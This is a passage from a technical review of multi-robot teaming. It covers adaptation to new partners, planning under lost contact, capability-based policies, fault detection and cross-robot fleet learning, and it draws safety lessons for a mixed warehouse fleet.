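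Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, varied partners, surroundings and team size together. Their method, HOLA, scores whole groups of robots instead of only pairs, since it may take three robots to encircle a target. During training, HOLA gives the learner more practice with partners that cooperate poorly. In the main task, three pursuers chased two evaders that moved twice as fast. Li and colleagues report that in simulation HOLA did better than every method they compared it with, and that the learned policies then worked on small drones and four-legged robots without further training.

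This is the closest of these experiments to a real fleet, but the drones and the four-legged robots worked in separate teams. In both cases, motion-capture cameras supplied the robots' positions and a central computer ran the policy. A cart in a warehouse would have to recognise its neighbours' behaviour from its own sensors, with racks blocking its view.

### Planning when robots lose contact

A robot that is out of radio range can't watch its teammates. *Epistemic Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Systems* (Bramblett and Bezzo, 2023) gives each robot two kinds of estimate to use when it is out of range. The robot's belief states are places where a teammate might be, given the last shared plan and a short list of possible faults. Its empathy states are places where its teammates might expect it to be.

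Suppose a cart and the drone lose contact for 20 seconds. The drone assumes a healthy cart has covered 30 metres of its route at 1.5 metres per second, and a damaged one 15 metres at half that speed. If the drone needs the cart, it looks at the 30-metre mark first and then at the 15-metre mark. The cart uses the same two estimates. If a fault limits it to 1.1 metres per second, it slows to 0.75 so that it will be at the second place the drone looks. The two can therefore find each other without exchanging a message.

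The method expresses these steps in epistemic logic, which has separate symbols for what a robot knows and what it believes. When the drone finds the first place empty, it knows that the cart is not following the first estimate and now believes that the cart is following the second. It doesn't assume that other robots out of contact have learned this too. Once the drone finds the cart, the two robots exchange news and plan again with the abilities that remain.

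Bramblett and Bezzo simulated teams of two to eight ground robots and drones searching for tasks in areas of 50 by 50 metres, with a radio range of 10 metres. They compared their method with robots that could always communicate and with robots that had to stay within radio range of one another. The table shows the average mission time in seconds.

| Method | No faults | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
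| Unlimited communication | 28.0 | 30.4 | 32.9 |
| Epistemic planning | 40.2 | 48.6 | 53.1 |
| Staying within range | 113.4 | 156.8 | 179.3 |

With epistemic planning, the robots took about a third of the time they needed when they stayed together. They took 44 to 61 per cent longer than with unlimited communication, although the paper calls the times similar. In a small laboratory trial with wheeled robots and one drone, the drone checked a faulty robot's expected locations one by one and found it at the third.

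The simulated faults always made a robot follow its second or third estimate, so its teammates had already allowed for every fault that occurred. A cart that a worker pushed into a side aisle would match none of the estimates. The experiments also measured how quickly the robots finished, but not how close they came to people or each other.

### From good scores to safe fleets

Most other tests in this field have a similar weakness, because the test partners resemble the training partners. In *JaxAHT*, CoMeDi produced some of the partners in both groups, so these were different individuals with habits shaped by the same method. *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) observes that teammates in past work mostly differ only in style, follow simple rules or fixed policies, and nearly always share the learner's goal. Carts from rival makers may differ in all these respects,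 and each may adapt to the other. If two carts each learn that the other usually gives way, both may enter the crossing.

These benchmarks are becoming more varied. *JaxAHT* also includes hand-written partners and partners based on recorded human play, and its researchers checked that most test partners call for different responses. Fixed partners are also scientifically useful because they show whether the learner adapts when nothing else does. But when Jing and colleagues took training and test partners from completely separate sources, their learners did about as well as chance. That result covers one game and a few related methods, so it does not show that ad hoc teamwork fails in general, but it does mean that success with one source of partners is weak evidence of success with another.

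An average score can also hide a dangerous misreading of a teammate. In the familiar kitchens, one method that Jing and colleagues tested averaged 7.4 points, the same as random play. But in one kitchen, with the partners that needed the most help, it scored −23.4 while the random agent scored 0. The method had actively interfered with these partners, but its good results with easier ones made up for this in the average.

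The more dangerous agent can even have the higher average score. Suppose a cart earns 10 points for driving straight over a crossing and 8 for waiting first, but loses 500 in a collision. A cart that never waits and collides once in 500 crossings averages (499 × 10 − 500)/500 = 8.98 points, more than a cart that always waits. In a test of 100 crossings, the cart that never waits would have an 82 per cent chance of having no collisions. HOLA's training involves the same kind of trade-off, because it subtracts penalties for broken safety limits from the reward. A larger penalty discourages violations but doesn't rule them out.

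Researchers can respond to this by reporting results with the worst partner as well as the average, and by counting collisions separately. They also need about 3,000 runs without a collision to be 95 per cent confident that collisions happen in fewer than one run in 1,000. Simulation makes this many runs practical. For example, *JaxAHT* trained 300 learners on one graphics processor in 126 minutes. Choosing the partners is harder, because 3,000 runs with patient carts don't show what will happen with a hurried one.

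The strongest reply is that a wrong prediction need not cause an accident. Albrecht and Stone recall that chess programs traditionally chose moves that would hold up against a perfect opponent, and that researchers turned to models of particular opponents to exploit their weaknesses. A cart can combine the two approaches by using its model to choose a fast route while a safety filter makes sure the cart could still stop if the neighbour did the worst thing physically possible. A wrong prediction would then delay the cart but not cause a collision, provided that the filter has accurate figures for how both vehicles move.

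However, planning for the worst case makes the carts slow down at every blind crossing, so an operator has a reason to base the filter on a prediction that a neighbour will probably give way. An error in the model can then cause a collision.

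## Experiments on teams whose members or abilities change

Predictions about a teammate often fail after a change, such as when a cart leaves to charge, its wheels wear, or its maker alters its software. The team then has to detect the change and correct its joint model before any member relies on the old one.

### From a change to a new plan

Engineers of self-adaptive software describe this work as a loop. The system monitors its members, checks whether its observations still fit its model, plans a response and carries it out. All four steps use the same model, which the system updates as it runs. In the warehouse, the dispatcher might record how long each cart takes per trip, find that cart 7 has been late six times in a row, and move its urgent orders to cart 9. The dispatcher also has to lower cart 7's listed speed, or it will give the cart another urgent order the next morning.

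Monitoring and analysis are easy if someone announces the change. When maker B publishes a new braking figure, the dispatcher only has to enter it. A sudden fault, such as a seized wheel, usually comes without a message, but it clearly changes how the cart behaves. A slow decline causes no such clear change. If a battery weakens a little every week, a dispatcher that compares each day with the day before may never notice.

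Planning a response to change can also be hard. In *Adaptation Needs in Robotic Systems*, Rostamnia, Filippone and colleagues (2026) identify six sources of a robot's need to adapt: its knowledge, perception, actuation, system resources, mission and environment. They reviewed 31 studies of behaviour trees, a common way to program robots in which designers write checks and fallback actions as branches. These trees work well for problems the designers foresaw. For example, a cart with a branch for blocked aisles can drive round a pallet. But an ordinary tree can't restructure itself while the robot runs, so the cart would need some other mechanism if its whole job changed.

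### Describing a robot by what it can do

If the joint model lists robots only by name, it has no useful entry for a new robot. A capability model describes each robot by values such as its top speed, load limit and sensor range, so a planner can treat an unknown cart like any other with the same values.

Someone still has to decide how these values determine which robot suits which task. *Robot-Task Suitability in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) distinguishes mandatory requirements from those that allow trade-offs. A cart with a 50-kilogram limit cannot take a 60-kilogram load however fast it is, but a slow cart can take an order that is due tomorrow. A weighted sum of speed and load limit would not capture this difference.

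Fu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *CASH*, use capability values to generate a separate policy for each robot. Their method relies on a hypernetwork, a neural network whose output is the set of weights for another network. At every time step, each robot does the following:

1. An encoder with a memory condenses the robot's observations *o* into a short list of numbers, *z*.
2. The hypernetwork *h* takes the observations, the robot's own capabilities *c* and its teammates' capabilities *C*, and produces the weights θ = *h*(*o*, *c*, *C*).
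3. A small network with the weights θ turns *z* into an action.

All robots share the encoder and the hypernetwork, so experience from one helps train the policy for all. The small final network differs from robot to robot. If a robot's listed speed falls, its final network changes at the next step without retraining.

Fu and colleagues compared CASH with two other shared policies, one that received the capability values as extra inputs and one that did not receive them at all. In a simulated firefighting task, three robots with different speeds and water capacities had to put out two fires. When the robots' abilities were outside the training range, CASH succeeded in 67 to 92 per cent of runs, depending on the training method, while the policy with extra inputs succeeded in 8 to 56 per cent. The gap was widest with imitation learning, which had far less training data. It was narrowest, at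 67 against 56 per cent, with a method whose results varied a lot between training runs.

Two further tasks used the Robotarium. In one, four robots carried materials from two loading zones to a drop-off zone. In the other, two robots sensed prey and two captured it. Fu and colleagues changed the robots' abilities during these tasks. In the failure test, a random robot lost 75 per cent of its speed or range halfway through. In the battery test, every robot lost a little speed or range at each step. The table below gives average rewards. Fu and colleagues do not say whether the scores under change come from simulated or physical runs. The spread of those scores resembles that of the simulated runs, so the table compares them with simulated scores without change.

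| Policy | Transport: no change | Failure | Battery drain | Capture: no change | Failure | Battery drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASH | 14.8 | 11.7 | 11.3 | 89.2 | 69.9 | 82.6 |
| Capabilities as extra inputs | 12.9 | 9.8 | 9.2 | 61.1 | 51.1 | 57.0 |
| No capability values | 2.3 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 64.7 | 56.3 | 61.1 |

CASH had the highest score in every column, which Fu and colleagues attribute partly to its ability to adjust during a run. The drops in score after a failure give that explanation less support. In the transport task, CASH and the policy with extra inputs both lost 3.1 points. In the capture task, CASH lost 22 per cent of its score, more than either of the others. Its lead after a failure therefore seems to come mostly from its higher score beforehand. Some loss is unavoidable because a slow robot delivers less. Comparing CASH with a team trained from the start for the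 damaged robot would show how much of the loss better adaptation could prevent.

In five physical runs of each task without such changes, CASH again scored highest, though its lead in the transport task was less than a point. No robots collided, but the Robotarium's safety barriers would have prevented collisions under any of the policies.

The main limitation for a warehouse is that CASH received the new capability values at every step, so the robots never had to discover the failure. Fu and colleagues assume that such values are easy to obtain from specifications or sensors and that messages always arrive. If the specification were out of date, as after maker B's silent update, CASH would generate policies for the old brakes. CASH also cannot use a kind of ability that was absent from training. If its list covers only speed and load, it has no input for a new cart's ability to open gates.

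### When agents and tasks both come and go

In the tests of PLATO, the agents' abilities stay the same, but agents leave and return while tasks appear and disappear. An ordinary policy network has one output for each possible action, so a network with ten outputs cannot choose an eleventh task. Saleh Abadi and colleagues avoid this by scoring whatever tasks are available.

Each agent first summarises the team by the mean, variance, minimum and maximum of its members' features. One network turns this summary into a list of numbers *q*, and another turns each task *x* into a list *k*ₓ. The task's score is

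*u*ₓ = **v** · tanh(*W*₁*k*ₓ + *W*₂*q*)

where training sets **v**, *W*₁ and *W*₂. The agent chooses each task with a probability proportional to exp(*u*ₓ), and doing nothing is always one of the options. Suppose the options have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The agent picks the first with a probability of 67 per cent. If a task with a score of 3 then arrives, the agent picks the new task with a probability of 64 per cent, and the network needs no new output.

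The team summary also has a constant length, but it loses detail. For example, a team of five carts with batteries at 10, 30, 40, 80 and 90 per cent has the same mean, variance, minimum and maximum charge as a team with batteries at 10, 20, 60, 70 and 90 per cent. Two carts in the first team can do a job that needs a battery at least half full, compared with three in the second.

Saleh Abadi and colleagues tested PLATO on simulated wildfires. Firefighting agents at fixed positions on a grid chose which nearby fire to fight, and left to refill when they ran out of suppressant. Putting out a fire of size *s* earned 2ˢ points, and letting it burn out lost the same number. The table gives average scores for the hardest setting, in which fires spread and also started at random. DICG and DGN learn to coordinate using graphs of the agents, but they were designed for fixed sets of agents and tasks.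 MOHITO was designed for changing tasks.

| Method | 3 × 3 grid | 4 × 4 grid | Trained on 2 × 3, tested on 3 × 3 | Trained on 2 × 3, tested on 4 × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLATO | 80.5 | 149.4 | 5.0 | 13.7 |
| DICG | 40.8 | 74.4 | 25.3 | 48.7 |
| DGN | 31.6 | 64.2 | 27.2 | 44.9 |
| MOHITO | 47.2 | 33.9 | −4.6 | 23.2 |

On familiar grids, PLATO scored far higher than the other learned methods. Simple rules outscored some of these other methods. On the 4 × 4 grid, the rule of always fighting the largest fire earned 80.6 points, more than any learned method except PLATO.

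PLATO's results on unfamiliar grids were mixed. It scored lower than DICG and DGN after training on the smallest grid, but a version trained on a 3 × 3 grid scored 50.4 on a 5 × 5 grid, against 21.5 for DICG. Adding a memory raised the two weak scores in the table to 18.5 and 38.0. Saleh Abadi and colleagues prove that PLATO can produce a valid choice for any number of agents and tasks, but these scores show that a valid choice can be poor.

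PLATO's agents can see every agent and task. *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems* (Eck, Shah and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that cannot communicate and have to infer which of their neighbours are present. Tracking whether each of 40 neighbours is present would multiply the number of possible states by 2⁴⁰, more than a trillion. The agents instead model a sample of neighbours and extrapolate to the rest. With 50 neighbours of one kind, modelling 34 is enough to estimate the share choosing each action to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. Modelling 18 gives a margin of 20 points.

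This approach worked in simulations with up to 50 agents, which could leave and return but not join for the first time. It could help a cart estimate how busy the loading ramp will be. But to avoid a collision, the cart must determine whether a particular vehicle is behind the next rack, and it can't do that by polling the others.

### Learning abilities from progress

A team can also estimate abilities from how well its members do their work. Emam, Mayya and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams*, give every robot a suitability score *s* for each task. Each task has a cost *V* that falls as the robot makes progress, such as the distance to a goal. At each step, their program calculates what the cost would be if the robot had moved as expected, and compares it with the actual cost:

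new *s* = old *s* + β(*V*expected − *V*actual)

Here β sets how fast the score changes. With β = 0.1, if a cart is still 10.5 metres from the ramp when it should be 10 metres away, its score for that trip falls from 1 to 0.95. If the cart keeps falling behind, the program eventually gives the trip to another cart, without having to identify whether the cause was mud, a worn wheel or a wrong specification.

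Emam and colleagues tested this on the Robotarium with six wheeled robots, three of which stood in for drones. The drones could not enter a no-fly zone and the other three robots could not cross a river, but the program had no information about either restriction. After several reassignments, the team reached all six goals in about a minute. One drone's score for a goal in the no-fly zone had fallen from 1 to 0.82.

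The score changes only while a robot is working on the task, so a cart that loses the ramp job because of a wet floor cannot regain its score when the floor dries. For temporary problems, Emam and colleagues add a term that slowly pulls each score back towards its original value. They tested this version with four robots and switched the restrictions halfway through. Three robots reached their new goals, but the recovery term could send the fourth back to a task it could not do. A slower recovery would have helped this robot, but would keep others off a task for longer after they became able to do it again.

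Learning from failed attempts is acceptable when failure only means arriving late, but it would be a poor way to discover that a tall cart tips over on a ramp.

### How much of the system must change

In *Modularity and Openness in Modeling Multi-Agent Systems*, Jamroga, Męski and Szreter (2013) propose a measure of how easily a system can accommodate agents joining or leaving. They count the fewest steps needed to alter the system after such a change so that it still has a required property. A system that needs fewer steps is more open.

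The example is a protocol that lets cryptographers at dinner find out whether one of them paid the bill, without revealing who. If every pair uses a separate channel, adding one person to a group of *n* takes 10*n* + 54 changes to the model, or 254 for a group of 20. If the cryptographers broadcast their messages, adding someone takes 54 changes whatever the size of the group. In a version without fixed identities, where participants find their own partners, adding someone takes no changes.

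Suppose each of 20 carts in the warehouse stores a separate following distance for every other cart. Adding a cart then requires at least 20 new entries, but it requires none if every cart broadcasts its own stopping distance and the others can use it.

The answer also depends on the required property. Suppose a maker A cart joins 12 carts from maker B. If the fleet only has to deliver orders, nothing else may need to change. But the maker A cart doesn't report people near it, so keeping people safe during overtaking could mean changing the rule in all 12 maker B carts. Jamroga and colleagues think the difference between no changes and even a few is larger than it looks, because someone then has to work out a correct procedure for making them.

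If the dispatcher stores one gap for all carts, it only has to correct that number after maker B's brake update. This counts as a small change under the measure, but the dispatcher can make it only if it finds out about the update.

### Detecting the change first

Change detection has largely been a separate field of research. *Resilient robot teams* (Bossens, Ramchurn and Tarapore, 2022) lists combining it with trial-and-error learning as an open problem. Most of the experiments above measure rewards or completed tasks, and give little information about how soon a team notices a change or how often it raises a false alarm.

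Cline, Macaranas and Farzan (2026), in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, include detection in the loop. They express every task as progress from 0 to 1, which allows them to monitor robots with quite different bodies in the same way. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy readings, predicts the next progress reading. The detector then calculates

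*d* = (reading − prediction)²/*S*

where *S* is the variance expected in a healthy robot. For a healthy robot, *d* averages about 1. Suppose the filter predicts progress of 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the reading is 0.34. Then *d* = (0.06/0.02)² = 9, well above 3.84, the level that a healthy robot exceeds 5 per cent of the time.

A separate check looks for robots that have stopped making progress. If either check keeps finding a problem, the detector labels the robot suspect and later faulty. The task allocator uses suspect robots only when there is no better option and bars faulty ones from critical tasks. It also penalizes every changed assignment, so that one fault doesn't cause reassignments across the whole team.

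Cline and colleagues simulated four robots with ten readings per second. The fault detector found a stopped robot within 0.4 seconds, a slipping robot after 0.8 seconds and a noisy sensor after 1.1 seconds. When messages stopped arriving, detection took tens of readings because the detector declares no new faults once its estimate becomes too uncertain.

It often missed small faults, so a slow decline could go unnoticed for weeks. Its accuracy was 26 per cent for a progress error of 0.028, 76 per cent for 0.036, 96 per cent for 0.040 and 8 per cent for an error of zero. These figures appear to be the shares of runs with an alarm, which would make the 8 per cent a false-alarm rate. Cline and colleagues also warn that a filter that adapts to recent variation can at first hide a small error.

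Requiring several suspicious readings in a row reduces false alarms but delays detection. If a healthy robot exceeds the limit in 5 per cent of readings and the readings are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000. At ten readings per second, this gives four or five false alarms per hour for each robot. Requiring five in a row reduces this to about one every 90 hours and adds 0.2 seconds of delay. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the detector uses a window of 15 readings, so consecutive results share most of their data. A cart waiting for a picker can also look stalled unless the detector accounts for planned pauses.

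Robots can also check each other. Bossens and colleagues describe swarms in which robots compare their neighbours' behaviour and vote on which ones are faulty, but note that a robot may behave unusually because of a local condition, such as a slippery patch of floor. In a mixed fleet of carts, a fairer test would compare carts of the same make in the same aisle.

Faults that come and go are harder to detect. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) identifies favourable conditions under which one method detects at least 75 per cent of faults, with a false-alarm rate of at most 10 per cent. These conditions include fairly frequent faults and few transmission errors. In a fleet of 25 carts with one faulty member, a detector performing at exactly these limits would flag on average 0.75 faulty carts and 2.4 healthy ones, so only about a quarter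 of its alarms would be correct.

A progress monitor might not detect Maker B's update. For a cart travelling at 1.5 metres per second, the gentler brakes add a quarter of a second to each planned stop, or 0.4 per cent of a one-minute trip. That delay would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation, but the longer stopping distance is enough to cause a collision. To detect the change, the dispatcher would have to monitor braking directly, for example by comparing each cart's deceleration with its listed value.

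Even then, the warning could come too late. A cart at full speed covers 1.65 metres in the 1.1 seconds that Cline and colleagues' detector needed to find the noisy sensor, and the gap between carts is only 1.2 metres. The dispatcher therefore has to keep a gap long enough for the weakest braking it has not ruled out, and can safely shorten the gap only after checking the brakes.

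## Trials with real robots that share what they learn

A cart that detects a slippery ramp can help other carts by warning them before they reach it. Researchers have passed such lessons between real robots since the early 2010s. How similar the robots must be depends largely on what they share, which may be maps, human corrections, recorded data, whole policies or pieces of control software.

### Maps, corrections and pooled data

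RoboEarth, the early cloud store of maps and task recipes, also let robots save motion plans, including failed ones, according to *A Survey of Knowledge Representation in Service Robotics* (2018). *ElasticROS* (2022) describes a demonstration in which four robots cared for patients in a simulated hospital and learned from one another through a cloud server. Robots of different models could use the same recipes because the recipes did not refer to particular hardware. Any robot could use a recipe for opening a pillbox if its own software could carry out the steps. But people had designed most of the recipes, and *Silicon Language* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) points out that the receiving robot did not test whether a recipe was useful or safe for its own body.

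In *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022), robots share human corrections. When a robot gets stuck or its policy is uncertain, a remote operator can take over, and the operator's recorded actions then help train the single policy that the whole fleet uses. Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and with four ABB YuMi arms, which two people supervised over the internet. The robots must all have the same inputs and possible actions, and each action must have the same effect on all of them.

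The researchers measured the fleet's reward per unit of human time, though they note that minimizing failures is another possible goal. The choice of measure affects how the fleet behaves. Early in training, their new method leaves fallen robots where they are so that operators can spend their time on more useful demonstrations. That may be efficient in a simulator, but in a warehouse a fallen robot can obstruct an aisle.

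Open X-Embodiment pools recordings from many laboratories for training. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that it covers 22 robots, 21 institutions and 527 skills. The robots can differ widely, but how much each robot benefits depends on how well the pool represents it. Even two ordinary robot arms can't use each other's recordings without adjustments. In *SPACE* (2026), researchers used 250 demonstrations from a UR5 arm to help train an FR3 arm. For three of the four tasks, they added 20 demonstrations from the FR3 and gave both arms equal weight in each training batch. They also replaced the UR5's joint readings with zeros, because the same reading can correspond to a different posture on another arm.

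### Learning from the fleet's own failures

All these methods need people to design recipes, correct robots or record demonstrations. Collective Experience Learning reduces that work by letting robots learn from each other's successes. Researchers from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI describe it in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026).

The policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images, joint readings and a written instruction into movements. People first trained it on each task by giving demonstrations and by taking over when a robot went wrong. From then on, operators only reset the table after each attempt and marked the attempt as a success or a failure. The rest of the training worked as follows:

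1. The program puts every successful attempt in a shared store, and the policy learns to imitate the actions in it.
2. From a failed attempt, the program takes a clip of up to three seconds that ends shortly before the recording does. It uses the clip only for searching, so the policy never imitates a failed action.
3. In each stored success, the program finds the stretch whose images and joint positions best match the clip. It allows for successes that took up to twice as long over the same movements.
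4. It picks the ten closest matches, adds a second before and after each, and raises their weight in training.
5. The updated policy returns to the fleet, and the robots produce new successes and failures with it.

The weights apply to action sequences one second long. After each search, the program calculates

new weight = 0.88 × old weight + *o*

where *o* is the share of the sequence that lies inside a matching stretch. Suppose two sequences both have a weight of 1, and only the first lies inside a match. Their weights become 1.88 and 0.88, so training uses the first about twice as often as the second. If many robots fail while closing the same box, the actions with which other robots closed it soon make up a large part of the training.

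The researchers tried this on five tabletop tasks. The table shows success rates over 120 trials per task, on two robots that had supplied no training data.

| Task | Robots in training | Before fleet learning (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 98.3 | 99.2 |
| Folding clothes | 16 | 85.8 | 98.3 |
| Charging a phone | 16 | 60.0 | 97.5 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 81.7 | 93.3 |
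| Packaging a phone | 96 | 79.2 | 98.3 |

The flower result could easily be chance, since failures fell only from two to one. The fall from 25 failures to two on phone packaging is a clear improvement, though 118 successes in 120 trials are compatible with a true success rate of about 94 to 99.5 per cent.

The search for matching successes was important. With 16 robots, the full method reached 86.7 per cent on phone packaging. When the researchers switched off the search and trained on all successes equally, the result fell to 64.2 per cent, lower than before fleet learning began. The full method also made the policy worse on packaging and stool assembly with only eight robots. The researchers suggest that a small fleet may not collect enough varied successes to match its failures.

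Every robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots had about six times as much combined practice time as 16. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the number of robots or the amount of data made the difference. Sixteen robots practising for six times as long might do just as well.

All the robots were two-armed AgiBot G2s with the same camera arrangement, and the training fleet worked at a single site. Robots of the same model still differ slightly in calibration and hardware, and the policy worked on the two test robots despite such differences. These tests do not show that it would work on another maker's robot, and the researchers leave mixed fleets for future work.

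### A fault every 22 minutes

The 96-robot run lasted one working day, with an hour's break for lunch. Thirty faults affected 22 of the robots. If faults that hit several robots at once are counted as one event, there was a fault about every 22 minutes. Most faults began with a computer or the network, for example when a machine ran out of memory.

When a robot failed, the system restarted only that robot's software and let the others carry on. Faults took up 8.3 of about 660 robot-hours, or 1.3 per cent. Using the recorded times, the researchers estimated that stopping the whole fleet for five minutes after every fault would have reduced the number of attempts by 14 per cent. The 1.3 per cent does not include ordinary pauses, such as waiting for someone to reset the table. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were carrying out a task at any moment.

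These faults were interruptions, not accidents, so their frequency is a poor measure of danger. The success rates count completed tasks, so they don't measure safety either. Some of the rules for success overlap with safety, such as those that fail a robot if it knocks over the vase or pokes the table during stool assembly. But in three of the tasks a robot also fails if it makes no progress for more than eight seconds, even though standing still may be safest when a hand is in the way.

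The operators monitored safety themselves, but the policy learned only from their success and failure marks. If an arm narrowly missed someone and then closed the box, the attempt would count as a success, and other robots could learn the same movement. A separate mark for dangerous attempts would let the program exclude those attempts.

### Knowledge packets between two unlike vehicles

Liu and colleagues worked with two much less similar robots. Di-Ting is an inspection vehicle that weighs 200 kilograms, turns by driving its wheels at different speeds and can reach 1 metre per second. Taurus carries goods, weighs 500 kilograms, steers like a car and can reach 9.7 metres per second. The researchers ran both for 30 days at a laboratory in Yulin, China, that imitates an underground coal mine.

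The robots exchange knowledge packets, each with a header, a body and metadata. The header records the packet's producer, purpose and requirements. The body holds the knowledge, such as a map, a learned policy or a description of a program. The metadata records the hardware and surroundings in which the producer tested that knowledge.

The main example is a packet that lets a robot follow a vehicle through dust. The packet's body describes nine processing steps, from cropping the laser scan to steering. Taurus steers by setting a wheel angle, which Di-Ting cannot use, so Di-Ting's software replaced the last step with one that sets a turning rate.

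The packet carries safety rules unchanged, such as that an emergency stop overrides every other command, or that the robot must stop if it has lost sight of the leading vehicle for three seconds. The receiving robot recalculates safety parameters, such as top speed and stopping distance, for its own body, and the new values must be at least as cautious as the old ones. In the warehouse, maker A's carts could pass the rule "never take the ramp faster than your tested speed" to maker B's carts, which would need their own figure in place of maker A's two metres per second.

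This division works only if the rules suit every robot. If a drone followed a cart's rule to cut its motors when it loses contact, it would fall. Maker B's overtaking rule would also be dangerous on another cart, because it relies on every parked vehicle reporting the people near it. Somebody therefore has to check the assumptions behind each rule before robots share it.

### How the receiver decides

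Before it adopts a packet, the receiving robot is supposed to carry out four steps:

1. *Pre-screening.* It compares the packet's requirements with its own hardware and surroundings, and rejects an obvious mismatch.
2. *Translation.* It adapts the body to its sensors and motors and recalculates the safety parameters.
3. *Trial.* It tests the result in simulation, then in a limited trial in the real world.
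4. *Verdict.* It labels the packet usable, partly usable or unusable. A packet that fails the safety criteria is unusable however much time it would save.

The robot phases in an accepted packet gradually. If the old and new values have the same form, as with controller settings, it can blend them. With a new program, it first runs the program alongside the old one without letting it control anything, then uses it in a few situations and finally everywhere. If performance falls below a set level, the robot rolls back to the old software. Rollback can't undo a collision, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so it protects people only if the monitor detects the problem before anyone is hurt. A blend can also be worse than either original. If the old controller would steer left round a pallet and the new one right, a blend could steer straight into it.

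The trial tested little of this procedure. The protocol for sending packets was not yet running, so operators copied the files by hand. Di-Ting pre-screened and translated the following packet, but the logs of its real-world trial were not available, and Liu and colleagues report no verdict. Neither robot had to roll back an adopted packet.

All five recorded following trials used Taurus, the vehicle that had originally produced the behaviour, and took place outside the simulated mine. One was a stationary test, and in another Taurus lost the leading vehicle and an operator had to intervene. The recordings don't show how often Taurus came too close, but they include speeds above its configured limit of 5.0 metres per second. Liu and colleagues attribute the highest reading, 5.58, to the resolution of the speed signal on a downhill stretch. In another run, however, Taurus drove at about 5.5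 metres per second or faster for 5 per cent of the time. A receiver that calculated its own limits from such a vehicle's settings would be relying on a limit that the vehicle did not keep to.

According to project records, adapting a capability took hours instead of days, but the longer times included developing the capability from scratch, while the shorter ones covered only adapting an existing one. The trial had no controlled comparison with engineers who adapted the same program without packets, so it can't show how much time the packets saved.

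One exchange with an obvious use for safety began when Di-Ting, while following a person downhill, mistook the person's lower body for part of the ground, lost track of them and stopped. The researchers turned this failure into a packet warning other robots not to copy Di-Ting's setting for ignoring the ground if they work on slopes steeper than about 8 degrees. Warnings like this may be easier than skills to share between different kinds of robots, because a robot that follows one unnecessarily usually loses only some convenience.

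### When shared learning makes a robot worse

Researchers can measure negative transfer by training a robot alone, training it again with others, and comparing the results. *Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Robot Datasets* (Abe, Osa and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 16 simulated walking robots, of which nine have four legs, six have two and one has six. A single policy learned from recordings of all of them. It received a description of each robot's body, so it could treat them differently.

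When the recordings came from robots that already walked well, sharing did no harm on average. The results changed when 70 per cent of each robot's data came from early in training, when it still walked badly. The table shows scores for some of the robots.

| Robot | Trained alone | Trained together |
|---|---|---|
| Unitree Go2 (four legs) | 13.8 | 52.4 |
| Unitree Go1 (four legs) | 14.5 | 40.1 |
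| ANYmal B (four legs) | 48.0 | 47.8 |
| Unitree H1 (two legs) | 54.5 | 6.0 |
| Unitree G1 (two legs) | 78.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of all 16 | 39.4 | 37.6 |

The fleet's average score fell by less than two points, even though two robots lost nearly all their ability to walk. An operator who approved a shared policy based on that average would have missed these failures, so every type of robot needs its own test before an update goes out.

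Abe and colleagues trace the losses to conflicting gradients. Suppose one robot's data would raise a parameter of the policy by 3, and another's would lower it by 2. Added together, the two changes raise it by 1. The first robot gets a third of the change it needed, and the second gets a change in the wrong direction. The researchers measure agreement between two gradients *g*₁ and *g*₂ by the cosine of the angle between them,

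*C* = *g*₁ · *g*₂ / (|*g*₁| |*g*₂|)

which is 1 when they point the same way and negative when they conflict. Conflicts became more common as the researchers added more bad data and more kinds of robot. Robots with similar bodies also tended to have gradients that agreed.

This is probably only part of the explanation. Among the six robots whose scores changed by more than 10 points, those with better-aligned gradients gained more. But ANYmal B had the worst average alignment of all 16 robots, and its score barely fell.

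As a remedy, Abe and colleagues grouped the robots by body and updated the shared policy one group at a time. They compared robots by describing each as a graph of its torso, joints and feet, including where the parts sit and how the motors respond. In a test on the difficult data, this raised the average score from 37.6 to 52.0. Random groups reached 38.7, and groups based mainly on the number of legs scored 34.5, worse than no grouping. Obvious categories such as "carts" and "drones" may therefore be a poor way to group warehouse robots.

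Part of the improvement came from the extra updates that grouping involves. Ordinary training reached 44.2 when given as many updates, so the grouping itself accounts for about 8 of the 14 points. Grouping also makes it harder to check an odd report from a member that may be faulty, because a small group has few other members to compare it with.

All these robots were simulated, and the evidence from real robots is more limited. Training a policy with corrections from only one AgiBot G2 could make it perform worse on the two test robots than before, even though all the robots were the same model. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

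Differences in sensors can also cause problems. *Latent Action Diffusion for Cross-Embodiment Manipulation* (2025) describes a policy shared by a robot hand and a simple gripper. In block stacking, joint training raised success at picking up the block by 25 percentage points for the hand and 13 for the gripper. In another task, only the hand had a wrist camera, and the policy came to depend on that view. *One-Policy-Fits-All* (2026) reports that simply mixing data from different hands and grippers helped only partly, and that describing actions in a common form that accounts for each hand's shape worked better.

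A variety of robot bodies can also help. *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) reviews work on walking in which adding more kinds of body made policies work on a wider range of robots than adding more data from the same bodies did. This is compatible with Abe and colleagues' finding that variety did little harm when the data were good. For a mixed warehouse, these results suggest keeping recordings of poor driving out of the shared pool, or at least marking them clearly, though deliberately corrupted data are a separate problem.

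### What can run in the cloud

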